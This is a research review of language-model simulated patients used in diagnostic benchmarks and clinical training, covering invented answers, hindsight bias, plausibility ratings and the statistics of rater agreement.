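Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested whether simulators that know a patient's final diagnosis invent laboratory results that point towards it. Five simulators invented results for real emergency admissions, with and without the diagnosis in the prompt. A statistical classifier trained only on real results then tried to identify the diagnosis from the invented ones. If knowing the diagnosis had influenced the invented results, the classifier should have done better when the simulator had it.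 The largest improvement was 1.4 percentage points.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the patient's history, included in both versions of the prompt, already revealed much of the diagnosis. The history came from the discharge summary, which hospital staff write after they know the diagnosis. From this history alone, a simple text classifier could pick the right one of 50 disease groups in 55.9% of cases, compared with 36.8% from the complaint the patient arrived with.

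Zhu, Li and Mao did find a bias toward typical results in patients whose real result was normal even though most people with their disease have an abnormal one. One simulator changed 61% of these results to the typical abnormal value when it had the full history and diagnosis, compared with 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. This is the distortion from the example, in which patients who should lack the typical finding receive it anyway.

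Invented test results may also make cases easier if the simulator knows the diagnosis. In 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually diagnose with laboratory tests, a doctor model included the right diagnosis in its top five answers 9.1 percentage points more often when the simulator knew the full history and diagnosis than when the simulator knew only the patient's sex and complaint. It also did 8.0 points better than with the patients' real results. Zhu, Li and Mao call this analysis exploratory. Their main test, on 721 cases with a weaker doctor model, found no difference, but that model made little use of laboratory results from any source, so the test couldn't settle the question.

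The study covers laboratory values, not conversation, and it used open models much weaker than today's best. If the finding also holds for conversation, deleting the diagnosis from a patient's profile won't remove the bias, because the recorded symptoms point to the same disease.

Invented answers can also lead the questioner away from the right diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues ran their system with six different language models handling the conversation, and examined 83 cases in which it had committed to a wrong diagnosis. In 41 of them, the system had recorded more than two "yes" answers for symptoms that weren't in the patient's profile. Consultations that ended in the right diagnosis averaged 1.3 such answers, and those that failed averaged 3.5. Some of these false answers could have come from the model that worded the question or the one that interpreted the reply, rather than from the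 simulated patient. But Kesmen and colleagues did observe their simulated patients giving plausible answers with no basis in the profile, despite an instruction to say "I'm not sure".

### Comparing the policies directly

A proper comparison would keep the cases, the doctor model and the patient model the same, and change only how the patient model replies when asked about details missing from its profile. No published experiment appears to do this.

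Kesmen and colleagues come closest to answering this question, though they didn't set out to. They ran the same doctor systems on two simulators that use patients from one synthetic dataset. The first is their own adaptation of Kyung and colleagues' simulator, whose patients sometimes improvised against instructions. The second is from another diagnostic system, MEDDxAgent, and its prompt makes "I don't know" the default for anything outside the profile. The table shows how often each doctor system committed to a diagnosis and how often its best guess was right, over 100 cases on each simulator. The first two systems are language models told to reason step by step, and the second is also told to use explicit probabilities. UoT plans a tree of yes/no questions.

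| Doctor system | Committed, first simulator | Committed, "I don't know" simulator | Best guess right, first simulator | Best guess right, "I don't know" simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 93% | 19% | 52% | 41% |
| Bayesian chain-of-thought | 92% | 36% | 60% | 41% |
| UoT | 100% | 100% | 28% | 5% |
| MEDDxAgent | 100% | 100% | 45% | 56% |
| MoBayes | 97% | 93% | 82% | 81% |

On the second simulator, the chain-of-thought doctor's best guess was right somewhat less often, but it committed to a diagnosis far less often, as one would expect if refusals keep its estimate below the confidence it needs to decide. UoT's performance dropped the most. Kesmen and colleagues explain that an "I don't know" gives it no branch of the tree to follow, so it can't make progress. MoBayes hardly changed, perhaps because it draws its questions from the same list of features that the dataset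 uses to describe patients, and so may run into fewer gaps.

Refusal alone can't explain these differences. The two simulators used different patients from the dataset and different prompts, and both prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when the profile had no answer. MEDDxAgent also did better on the second simulator, which its own developers had written. Still, the results suggest that the harm a refusal does depends heavily on how the questioner handles it, so doctor models might rank differently with a patient that improvises than with one that refuses.

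Studies disagree about how much results depend on which model plays the patient. Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-Chat and found that the accuracy of their doctor models followed much the same pattern. Zhu, Li and Mao cite a 2026 audit by Dutta and colleagues, *PULSE-CARE*, in which scores changed substantially with the simulator. Neither result isolates the effect of the instruction on how to handle missing details, since two models can follow the same instruction to different degrees.

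Kesmen and colleagues also varied the patient's personality across the same 50 cases. The distrustful patient withholds information and answers curtly, so it resembles a patient that refuses to answer, except that its profile contains the answers. With a cooperative patient, a doctor model working alone committed to a diagnosis in 78% of cases and was right in 64% of those, or about 25 correct diagnoses. With the distrustful patient, it committed in only 36% of cases but was right in 89% of those, or about 16 correct diagnoses. The paper is inconsistent about whether this doctor was GPT-5.4 or the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, so part of the gap could come from a change of model.

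## What do models invent when they are allowed to?

How much an invented answer misleads a doctor depends on what the model makes up. The most detailed early evidence comes from the Tübingen study of Mr. Wunderlich, published in January 2024. Holderried and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's answers by the source of their content and rated how well each one suited the patient. The study covered only one case, 28 students, 826 exchanges and one outdated model. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to answer briefly from the information provided. The parts of the prompt printed in the paper contain no rule for missing information, so the model was free to improvise but was not asked to.

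### What Mr. Wunderlich made up

One researcher read every exchange and discussed the unclear ones with a colleague. They split the 33 exchanges that touched on several topics, which gave 860 question-answer pairs. In 833 pairs they could judge whether the script covered the question, and in 195 of those (23.4%) it did not. The table shows where the answers' content came from, excluding the few they couldn't classify.

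| Student's message | Stated in the script | Implied by the script | Fictitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the script covers explicitly | 471 | 22 | 6 |
| Question it covers indirectly or in part | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| Question it does not cover | 36 | 49 | 110 |
| Remark, not a question | 5 | 8 | 8 |

When the script did not cover a question, 56.4% of the answers were fictitious, and the rest drew on the script. For example, when a student asked about pain, which the script did not cover, Mr. Wunderlich replied that he had noticed no particular pains, "except maybe occasional muscle cramps in my legs". The cramps come from the script, but the model invented the denial of other pain, so an answer that draws on the script can still include invented details.

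Models also invented details in response to questions that the script covered at least in part (17 fictitious answers) and to remarks such as a goodbye (8). Together, these make up almost a fifth of the fictitious answers in the table. A rule that applies only when the profile has no answer would miss many of these 25.

A fictitious answer can still fit the patient, so the researchers also rated all 860 pairs for medical plausibility on a five-point scale.

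| Rating | Meaning | Example from Mr. Wunderlich's answers |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Plausible, highly specific to the case | He drinks 4–5 liters a day and is noticeably thirstier |
| +1 | Plausible, relevant to the case | He has no particular pains except perhaps leg cramps |
| 0 | Plausible, not specific to the case | He had a hernia operation three years ago |
| −1 | Rather implausible | He eats a fairly balanced diet |
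| −2 | Very implausible | He drinks 10–12 liters a week |

The top three ratings all count as plausible and differ only in how relevant the answer is to the illness. The hernia operation is in the script, but the answer scores 0 because it reveals little about why the man feels sick. The important distinction for judging inventions is therefore between 0 and −1.

Holderried and colleagues found 842 of the 860 answers (97.9%) plausible. Most of the implausible ones were inventions. Of the 140 fictitious answers in this analysis, 11 (7.9%) were implausible, compared with 1 of the 136 answers that the script implied and 2 of the 578 that it stated. An invented answer was more than 20 times as likely to be implausible as one taken directly from the script. Even so, 92% of the inventions were plausible, and half of them scored +1 or +2, so GPT-3.5 was often adapting its inventions to this patient.

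The paper gives two different totals for implausible answers. The abstract reports 14, while the overall ratings show 16, of which 14 were rather implausible and two very implausible. The comparison by source also totals 14, probably because the researchers could not assign two of the 16 answers to a source. The percentages above use the total of 14, and the description of errors below uses 16.

### Why some inventions did not fit

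The researchers call seven of the 16 socially desirable. When students asked about his eating habits, Mr. Wunderlich repeated popular dietary advice. He also said he had exercised regularly until his illness stopped him. Neither answer suits a man with long-standing obesity who has tried diets without success. His thirst, frequent urination and weight loss suggest diabetes, and a student who believed these answers would overlook two risk factors for it.

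Four answers broke the role: two offers to help the doctor, the remark about being a language AI, and one in which Mr. Wunderlich addressed the doctor as "Mr. Wunderlich." In one other answer he denied the dizziness in his script, and in another he blamed his poor appetite on his weight loss, which gets cause and effect backwards. The paper does not describe two of the rather implausible answers.

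The remaining error was arithmetic. When asked how much he drinks in a week, Mr. Wunderlich said 10 to 12 liters, but the script's daily figure comes to 28 to 35 liters a week. His answer works out to about a liter and a half a day, which is normal, so the mistake removed an important sign of high blood sugar.

Both very implausible answers, the one about being a language AI and the one about his drinking, were counted as fictitious, though neither was an attempt to fill a gap with a fitting detail. Without them, 9 of 138 inventions (6.5%) were implausible.

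Holderried and colleagues attribute the socially desirable answers to how the model reasoned. To fill a gap well, a model has to reason abductively, which means finding the conclusion that best fits the known facts of the case. It should infer that an overweight, inactive man whose diets have failed probably doesn't eat very well. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 sometimes reasoned deductively instead, applying a general principle about healthy eating to this man. They conclude that a script needs more detail wherever a patient departs from social norms.

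This explanation fits the diet answers, but the study did not test it. GPT-3.5 might have reproduced the way people talk to doctors about food, since many real patients describe their diet as better than it is. In that case, the answer was realistic as something a patient would say and doubtful only as a fact about what he eats. Anyone rating plausibility has to decide which of the two to judge.

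### Do newer models invent more plausibly?

In the Tübingen group's second study, *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking*, published in August 2024, Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2024) had 106 students each interview a patient played by GPT-4 for up to eight minutes. They used a revised prompt instructing the model to answer in one or two sentences, never to offer assistance, and never to ask a question unless told to. They rated 410 exchanges from the first fifth of the conversations and judged 407 answers plausible, none implausible, and three neither.

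GPT-4 clearly made fewer mistakes overall, including fewer breaks from the role, although the new prompt may explain some of the improvement. The study contains much less evidence about improvisation, because only 13 of the students' questions fell outside the script. Those were 3.2% of the exchanges, compared with 23.4% in the first study. The researchers had filled some gaps in the script after the first study, and the time limit may have kept students to standard questions. If GPT-4 had invented an answer to all 13 and was as prone to implausible inventions as GPT-3.5, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that all 13 answers were plausible (0.921¹³ ≈ 0.35).

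One question the script didn't cover was whether anyone around the patient had been ill. Mr. Wunderlich replied that both his sons were fit and that his wife hadn't been feeling sick either. The sons come from the script, but GPT-4 made up their good health. The answer is sensible, but it would steer a student away from suspecting an infection that spreads within a household.

*Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (2025) reports a larger set of inventions, from cases about care around the time of surgery. A language model answered 547 questions across five cases. In 79 answers (14.4%), it supplied content that the script lacked, and the study found no inappropriate fabrication among them. At GPT-3.5's rate of implausible inventions, 79 in a row with none implausible would happen only about once in 600 attempts. But the comparison is loose, because "inappropriate" may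 be a more lenient standard than "rather implausible", and a balanced diet for Mr. Wunderlich might well have been acceptable under it.

All four errors this study found were wrongful refusals, in which the model said information was unavailable although the script contained it. The questions concerned an electrocardiogram, ketone levels, the patient's height and weight, and injuries other than the one that needed surgery. A student who asks for ketone levels and is told they are unavailable may drop a correct line of inquiry, so in these cases the model's refusals did more harm than its inventions.

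Newer models also seem to stay in character better. *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients*, a 2026 dentistry study that used GPT-4o, cites earlier reports that GPT-3.5 struggled to stay in the role of a patient. It suggests that older models were worse at following instructions and could process less text at once.

No published study appears to have used a model released in 2026 to repeat the full Tübingen analysis, which sorted each answer by source and then rated it. More recent studies measure other things, such as how often models invent medical details and whether those details stay the same.

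### How the patient's manner changes what a model invents

A profile often specifies how a character behaves as well as what has happened to them. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) varied that behavior systematically in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*. They drew on the All of Us Research Program, which holds health records from volunteers across the United States, including 58,446 people with major depression. They assembled 60 medical profiles from statistics on these records. Each profile contained about eight features, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a procedure, compared with about 99 in a typical record, so most of a person's medical history was missing.

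GPT-4.1 played the patients in 500 conversations with a decision aid, a program that asks about a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. For each question, the model first picked the relevant numbered facts from the profile, then reworded them to suit the patient's way of speaking and wrote a reply. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, acted as an LLM judge and labeled each medical concept in the replies as accurate, inaccurate or unsupported by the profile.

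Overall, 2.3% of 8,210 concepts were unsupported. The table shows how this share varied with the patient's behavior and health literacy (the ability to understand and use medical information). It also includes two styles of speech that Shawon and colleagues modeled on mental illness.

| Behavior | Way of speaking | Medical concepts | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Limited health literacy | 863 | 0.3% |
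| Cooperative | Functional health literacy | 952 | 0.4% |
| Cooperative | Proficient health literacy | 981 | 1.0% |
| Cooperative | Depression | 842 | 0.8% |
| Cooperative | Illness anxiety | 1,192 | 1.3% |
| Distracted | Functional health literacy | 988 | 10.0% |
| Adversarial | Functional health literacy | 1,095 | 0.7% |

The distracted patients invented medical details 25 times as often as cooperative patients with the same health literacy. They produced about 99 unsupported concepts, roughly half of all those in the study. This is probably because a distracted patient has to wander off the subject, and a profile of eight medical facts contains no other subjects, so the instruction to act distracted was in effect an instruction to improvise. In the paper's sample reply, the patient loses track of the question, mentions having forgotten something the day before, and adds that the dog wouldn't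 eat. Distracted patients also gave the longest replies, averaging between 61 and 82 words depending on how they spoke.

Shawon and colleagues attribute the adversarial patients' low rate to their short replies, which leave little room for error. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because these patients expressed more medical concepts than the cooperative ones. Perhaps a hostile patient can fill the rest of a reply with complaints about the question, which need no medical detail.

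The differences between health literacy levels are much less certain. The 1.0% for patients with proficient literacy represents about ten concepts, and the 0.3% for those with limited literacy about three. Shawon and colleagues point out that proficient patients use more medical terms, which gives them more opportunities to add one that isn't in the profile. With counts this small, chance could also explain much of the gap.

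Most of the inventions were mundane. Two people checked 100 conversations by hand and found 109 unsupported details, mainly passing mentions of drugs, such as Tylenol, ibuprofen and vitamins, and of minor symptoms, such as a headache or neck pain. These details are highly plausible because almost anyone could truthfully mention them. Some still matter for the task. Ibuprofen, for example, raises the risk of bleeding in people who take sertraline, one of the antidepressants in the study.

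The decision aid also recorded 151 concepts that were not in any patient's profile, including 84 medications and 57 procedures. Shawon and colleagues attribute these to elaboration during the conversations.

The percentages in the table are probably too low. On the conversations that people also checked, Claude found only 76 unsupported details where the human annotators had found 109. They are also not comparable with the Tübingen figures, since Holderried and colleagues counted whole answers and Shawon and colleagues counted medical concepts. (Kyung and colleagues, for their emergency patients, counted sentences.)

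Manner had a much larger effect here than the choice of model had in *VeriSim*. That simulator's hallucination rate was 6.7% with Llama 3.1 and 7.1% with Qwen 2.5, two open models from different companies.

### Inventions that differ between interviews

A plausible invention can still cause trouble if the next interviewer hears a different one. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated psychiatric patients at Johns Hopkins University so that different interviewers could question the same person. Their first version used a prompt containing the patient's history and an instruction to stay in character. In pilot tests, this version invented medical history and then changed it during the interview. They replaced it with one that draws on a fixed set of memories written in advance.

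The new version was much more stable. Six clinicians and ten runs of a GPT-4o interviewer questioned two such patients, and Shi and colleagues checked ten facts about each. The patients deviated on two of the 20 facts. One mentioned drinking wine occasionally, although the profile listed no alcohol use. The other patient's profile did not specify whether they had ever had therapy, and the patient described past psychotherapy in one session but denied it in two others.

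Each answer about therapy would be believable to a rater who read only one transcript, because someone seeking psychiatric care may or may not have seen a therapist before. None of the clinicians reported a factual inconsistency, but each had conducted only one interview. The difference between the answers matters when comparing interviewers, because a clinician who hears about earlier therapy will ask what it was for and whether it helped.

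### When the patient should be unsure

Models can also fail by answering where a real person would hesitate, forget or admit to not knowing. In Denecke's *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (2025), four hospital physicians each interviewed three simulated patients for two to five minutes, then rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement that the patient showed realistic uncertainties and memory lapses, the average ratings were 3.0 for GPT-4, 3.75 for Grok 3 and 4.0 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4's 3.0 was the lowest average for any model on any statement, although it averaged 4.75 for the coherence of its symptoms.

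These ratings are weak evidence about which model is best, because each model played a different case, the physicians knew which model they were talking to, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences between statements are more informative. Averaged over the three models, the simulated patients scored lowest on realistic uncertainty and realistic emotion, both about 3.6, and scored 4.5 on giving a realistic timeline of their illness.

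*Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's answers with those of 96 people who read discharge instructions, the written advice a patient receives on leaving hospital, and answered ten multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered the same questions after being prompted to imagine itself as a patient with a particular background, such as someone without a college degree. On three questions about whether readers knew the names of their medications, the side effects and their diagnosis, some people chose "I don't know", but GPT-4 never did. On another question, about which foods or activities to avoid, GPT-4 favored "Avoid strenuous exercise", which is common advice after a hospital stay, while people more often said they didn't know.

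GPT-4 also rated the text as easier than people did. Of the people who read one long, difficult set of instructions, 30% rated it somewhat or extremely difficult to understand, while GPT-4 never gave it either rating. A hospital that tested its leaflets on these simulated readers would miss the people who most needed clearer ones.

However, when the same study asked about the diagnosis, GPT-4 chose "I don't know" more often than people did, while people tended to choose "Not provided". Ma and colleagues suggest that people recognized that the document lacked the information, whereas the model treated the omission as the patient's uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues' patient who wasn't sure whether he smoked is a similar case. GPT-4 therefore gave "I don't know" in the wrong place, as well as avoiding it elsewhere.

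Those experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, but newer ones have related problems. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, people repeated about seven digits in order on average, while every model repeated 20 without error. Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on this test, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. Across all the tests, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the most advanced models were better at simulating human forgetting.

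Taking information away worked better. Wang and colleagues had each model condense what it had read into at most four short notes, then answer from the notes alone. The models' scores then came closer to human scores on most tests, although they did not always forget the same things as people. A model playing a patient can normally see its whole profile throughout the interview, so when it is prompted to be forgetful, it has to ignore text that it can still read.

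Forgetting a list of digits differs from being vague about when a cough began, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison for how patients talk. The researchers took 21 recorded interviews in which actors played patients with breathing problems and turned what each actor said into a profile. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered the same 1,095 questions from the doctors.

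Their prompt distinguishes between kinds of missing information more carefully than most. If an entry reads "unknown to the patient", the model must reply that the patient doesn't know. The model must sound unsure if the patient is unsure, and deny having a symptom if the symptom is absent. If an entry reads "unknown to the transcript", the model must "make up a relevant response". In the sample profile, the patient's name, age and immunizations have this last label.

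Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not check whether the invented details were clinically accurate. Their method would also have produced few of them, because the questions came from the same interviews as the profiles. The profile could usually include the actor's answer to whatever the doctor had asked.

They did measure how the replies sounded. The actors used an average of 1.12 interjections per reply, which include fillers and expressions of hesitation. All ten models used fewer, from 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.48 for Mistral Small. Most also gave longer replies. The actors averaged about 13 words, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly matched, while several other models used around 40. An "um" is only a rough sign of doubt, but a long, fluent reply gives the doctor little indication of which details the patient is sure about.

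Long replies can also give away too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing as one of the most common problems with simulated patients. A vague patient can still be accurate. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a simulator that reports symptoms less specifically and treats anything missing from its profile as uncertain or unknown. Three annotators checked 265 of its replies and found that only 0.75%, or about two, contradicted the profile.

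The models in the comparison with actors also added feelings. A program that classifies emotion in text labeled 69.3% of the actors' replies neutral and 2.6% fearful. On average, it labeled the models' replies neutral 18 percentage points less often and fearful about seven points more often. A doctor who hears fear in a simulated patient's answer may spend time on reassurance or suspect a more serious illness, even though the actor playing the same patient rarely expressed fear.

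## How is the plausibility of an invented detail rated?

Someone has to judge whether invented details suit a simulated patient, because counting them only shows how often the patient goes beyond its profile. Kyung and colleagues designed their simulator, PatientSim, to answer questions its profile doesn't cover. They collected every sentence that contained a new detail and had both a language model and doctors rate how plausible it was.

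### The patients and their interviews

PatientSim's profiles come from MIMIC, a research database of anonymized records from a hospital in Boston. The 24 items in each profile include:

- age, gender and race
- social details such as smoking, exercise, occupation and living situation
- allergies, medicines, medical devices, past illnesses and family illnesses
- the visit itself, including the main complaint, the symptoms present and denied, a pain score and the diagnosis

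Some items came straight from tables in the database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the rest from discharge summaries and filled in missing lifestyle details before the interviews began.

Every patient had one of five conditions: a heart attack, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blocked intestine or a stroke. The researchers left out visits with more than one diagnosis code. They had Gemini score how well each profile matched its diagnosis, and kept only those that scored at least 3 out of 5. This left 170 profiles, and they used 52 of them to test accuracy and plausibility.

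Eight language models played these 52 patients, with GPT-4o mini as the doctor. The doctor could ask up to 30 questions, and the patient could use at most three sentences per reply. Every patient in this test had a neutral personality, intermediate English, a good memory and no confusion.

### From a sentence to a score

Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the scoring, reading each sentence of the patient's replies together with the conversation up to that point. Suppose a 72-year-old woman has pneumonia, and her profile lists three days of coughing but doesn't mention contact with sick people. The doctor asks whether anyone around her has been ill. She replies, "I've been coughing for three days, and my grandson had a bad cold when he stayed with us."

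Gemini first classifies the sentence as politeness, emotion, inquiry, information, or "meta-information", which covers remarks about the conversation or the patient's own memory. A sentence with any factual content counts as information, so this one stays in the evaluation. A bare "I don't remember" would count as meta-information, which the evaluation ignores, so the plausibility scores don't cover refusals.

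Next, Gemini marks the profile items that the sentence mentions. Here it should mark the present illness, because of the cough.

Gemini then runs an entailment test on each marked item. This standard language-processing task checks whether one text follows from another. The item can entail the sentence, contradict it, or do neither, which is labelled "neutral". The woman's sentence would probably pass, because Kyung and colleagues describe entailment as consistency with the item, and the cough is consistent with it. In strict logic the whole sentence would be neutral, because nothing in the profile implies that the grandson had a cold. If the woman had said she'd been coughing for a month, the item would contradict her.

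In a separate step, Gemini checks whether the sentence contains anything that is not in the profile. The grandson's cold is new, so the sentence counts as both supported and unsupported. Gemini then rates the plausibility of the whole sentence, including the half that came from the profile, from 1 to 4. Catching an infection from a child in the house makes medical sense, so this sentence would probably get a 4.

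### What counts as a new detail

The check for new details follows written rules that medical experts reviewed. The first four examples in the table come from the instructions to Gemini, and the last applies the rule on allergies to latex.

| What the patient mentions | What the profile contains | New detail? |
|---|---|---|
| A heart problem | Coronary artery disease | No |
| Sharp pain | Pain | Yes |
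| Taking aspirin daily | Aspirin, with no frequency | Yes |
| Taking aspirin for heart failure | Aspirin and heart failure, listed separately | Yes |
| Having no latex allergy | An allergy list without latex | No |

A sentence that mixes known and new details counts as new. An informational sentence also counts as new if Gemini finds no related profile item or if every related item is neutral.

The latex rule treats anything the profile doesn't mention as absent. It applies to allergies, family history, medical devices and medicines, but not to symptoms. If the profile doesn't mention asthma in the family, "No, nobody has it" is not a new detail and gets no plausibility rating, while "Yes, my sister has it" does. A patient who denied everything on these four topics would not appear to invent anything, even though some of those denials could mislead a doctor.

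The aspirin rule has the opposite effect, because it counts very small additions. Most people who take aspirin for their heart take it every day, so when a patient mentions this, the statement will almost always get a 4. Such statements raise the average plausibility rating but show little about how well a model invents a symptom or a past illness.

The researchers labeled 411 sentences from ten other interviews by hand to test how well Gemini detects new details. Of the sentences Gemini flagged, 84% contained a new detail (a precision of 0.84), and it found 86% of the sentences it should have flagged (a recall of 0.86). GPT-4o had slightly better precision (0.89) but missed more than a third of the new details.

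When Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, played the patients, Gemini flagged 817 sentences as containing new details. If Gemini was as accurate as in the test, about 130 of those sentences contained nothing new, and it missed about 110 others that did. Neither Gemini nor the doctors rated the missed sentences.

### How the accuracy score works

Sentences that relate to the profile get a separate accuracy score. The paper prints this formula for a dialogue D, here in slightly simplified notation:

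Entail(D) = Σ ( 1[s is information] × maxₖ( rₖ × 1[item k entails s] ) ) ÷ Σ 1[s is information]

Both sums run over every sentence s that the patient says. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and rₖ is 1 if the sentence relates to profile item k. The maximum equals 1 if at least one related item entails the sentence. Read literally, the formula counts a sentence as accurate even if one item entails it and another contradicts it.

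This formula's denominator includes all informational sentences, even pure inventions, which no profile item can entail. The paper calculates its reported scores by dividing by supported sentences instead. Llama 3.3 produced 2,087 informational sentences, of which 1,654 were supported and 1,623 entailed. The printed formula gives 1,623 ÷ 2,087, or 77.8%, but the reported score is 98.1%, which is 1,623 ÷ 1,654. The patient rarely got its profile wrong when it talked about it, but the profile entailed only 77.8% of all its informational sentences.

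Nearly half of the sentences that Gemini flagged as containing a new detail also contained a supported one. The 1,654 supported sentences and the 817 with a new detail add up to 384 more than the total, so 384 sentences were in both groups.

Only 31 of Llama 3.3's sentences were rated as contradicting the profile, and many of those ratings were debatable. For example, Gemini flagged a contradiction when a patient said a symptom had started suddenly and the record dated it to two weeks earlier, although both can be true. Some records were inconsistent, such as one that listed a patient as widowed in one place and as caring for a spouse in another.

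Kyung and colleagues also had Gemini read each finished interview, write out the profile it implied, and rate how well this matched the original on a four-point scale. The eight models averaged between 3.24 and 3.50 overall, but only 2.85 to 3.18 on items about the current visit. The researchers attributed these lower scores to symptoms being subjective and needing detailed questions. Invented details could also have lowered the scores, since Gemini would have copied them into the reconstructed profile.

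### Eight models with nearly the same score

The table gives the main results for each model that played the patients.

| Patient model | Informational sentences with a new detail | Supported sentences that fit the profile | Average plausibility (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 98.1% | 3.963 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 96.8% | 3.955 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.6% | 97.8% | 3.953 |
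| GPT-4o mini | 42.8% | 96.8% | 3.929 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.8% | 95.4% | 3.928 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 41.6% | 96.8% | 3.911 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 94.4% | 3.897 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3% | 93.9% | 3.862 |

About a third to a half of the patients' factual sentences contained something not in the profile, even though the profiles had 24 items and Gemini had already filled in many of the blanks. This is far more than the 2.3% that Shawon and colleagues found, mainly because they counted medical concepts. If the profile lists aspirin, a sentence about taking it daily counts as new here but wouldn't in their study.

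The two smallest models had the lowest plausibility scores. According to Kyung and colleagues, small models more often contradicted the patient's medical history or their own earlier answers in the interview.

Differences of a hundredth of a point, such as the one between Llama 3.3 and Gemini, don't establish a ranking. The researchers ran the experiment only once because of its cost. The doctor's questions also depended on the patient's answers, so the interviews differed somewhat between models.

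The averages also don't show how bad the worst inventions were. Llama 3.3's 817 sentences scored about 30 points below a perfect total. That could mean 30 sentences scored 3, which the scale describes as plausible with minor inconsistencies or a lack of support, or that ten scored 1, which means they clearly contradict the profile or the conversation. A medical student would barely notice the 3s, but ten contradictions in 52 interviews could confuse several students.

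### What the doctors thought

Kyung and colleagues then had four general practitioners, all of whom had worked in emergency departments, rate the sentences that Gemini had flagged in Llama 3.3's interviews. Three doctors rated each interview, so each doctor covered 39 of the 52 interviews and about 616 sentences. They saw the patient's full profile beside the conversation, with the flagged sentences highlighted.

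The doctors gave an average plausibility rating of 3.91. They spent about six minutes on each interview, or 23 seconds per flagged sentence, including time to read the profile and the conversation. That is enough to notice an obvious contradiction but leaves little time to think through what a detail implies for the diagnosis.

Clinician C was the most generous, with an average of 3.985, and Clinician D was the strictest, with 3.781. D deducted nearly 15 times as many points per sentence as C did. Even so, the paper reports high agreement between them, 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement across all six pairs of doctors ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

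### Why kappa and AC1 disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sentences to which two raters give the same score. But if almost every sentence gets a 4, two raters will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used statistic for this purpose, and Gwet's AC1, the one in the PatientSim paper, both try to correct for this. They have the same form:

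(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two clinicians rate 1,000 invented sentences, and we record only whether each sentence gets the top score.

| | B gives the top score | B gives less |
|---|---|---|
| A gives the top score | 920 | 30 |
| A gives less | 30 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 940 of 1,000 sentences, or 94%. Each gives the top score to 95% of sentences. For kappa, chance agreement is how often they would agree if they scored independently at these rates, which is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

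For two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. The same ratings therefore show excellent agreement by AC1 but poor agreement by the other statistic. B marked down only 20 of the 50 sentences that A marked down, so the clinicians agree that most of the inventions are fine but often disagree about which ones aren't.

Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, defends its smaller correction in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. Gwet argues that raters don't guess about easy cases, so only hard ones can produce agreement by chance. Kappa is calculated as if any rating could be a guess. Under AC1, lopsided ratings imply that few cases were hard, so the correction is smaller. AC1's formula also divides the correction by the number of categories minus one. If the clinicians in the example had four scores to choose from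 and used only 3 and 4, estimated chance agreement would fall from 9.5% to about 3.2%.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all ratings are the same. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three people labeled 200 responses from AI models and agreed 99.0% of the time on one of the labels, yet the average kappa was only 0.17. About 99.3% of the ratings were the same, so each person chose the rarer option only once or twice, and a single disagreement could change kappa a lot. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* makes a similar case for AC1, using diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients, with kappa ranging from 0.57 to 1 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1.

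However, AC1 can be high even when raters never agree on which cases belong in the rarer category. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) points out that, with two categories, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is actually the rate at which independent raters would disagree. As ratings become more lopsided, this rate falls and AC1 rises, even if the share of matching ratings stays the same. In the paper's example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive but never rate the same case negative. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

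Vach and Gerke also object to describing AC1 values with the labels that researchers use for kappa, such as "substantial" or "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

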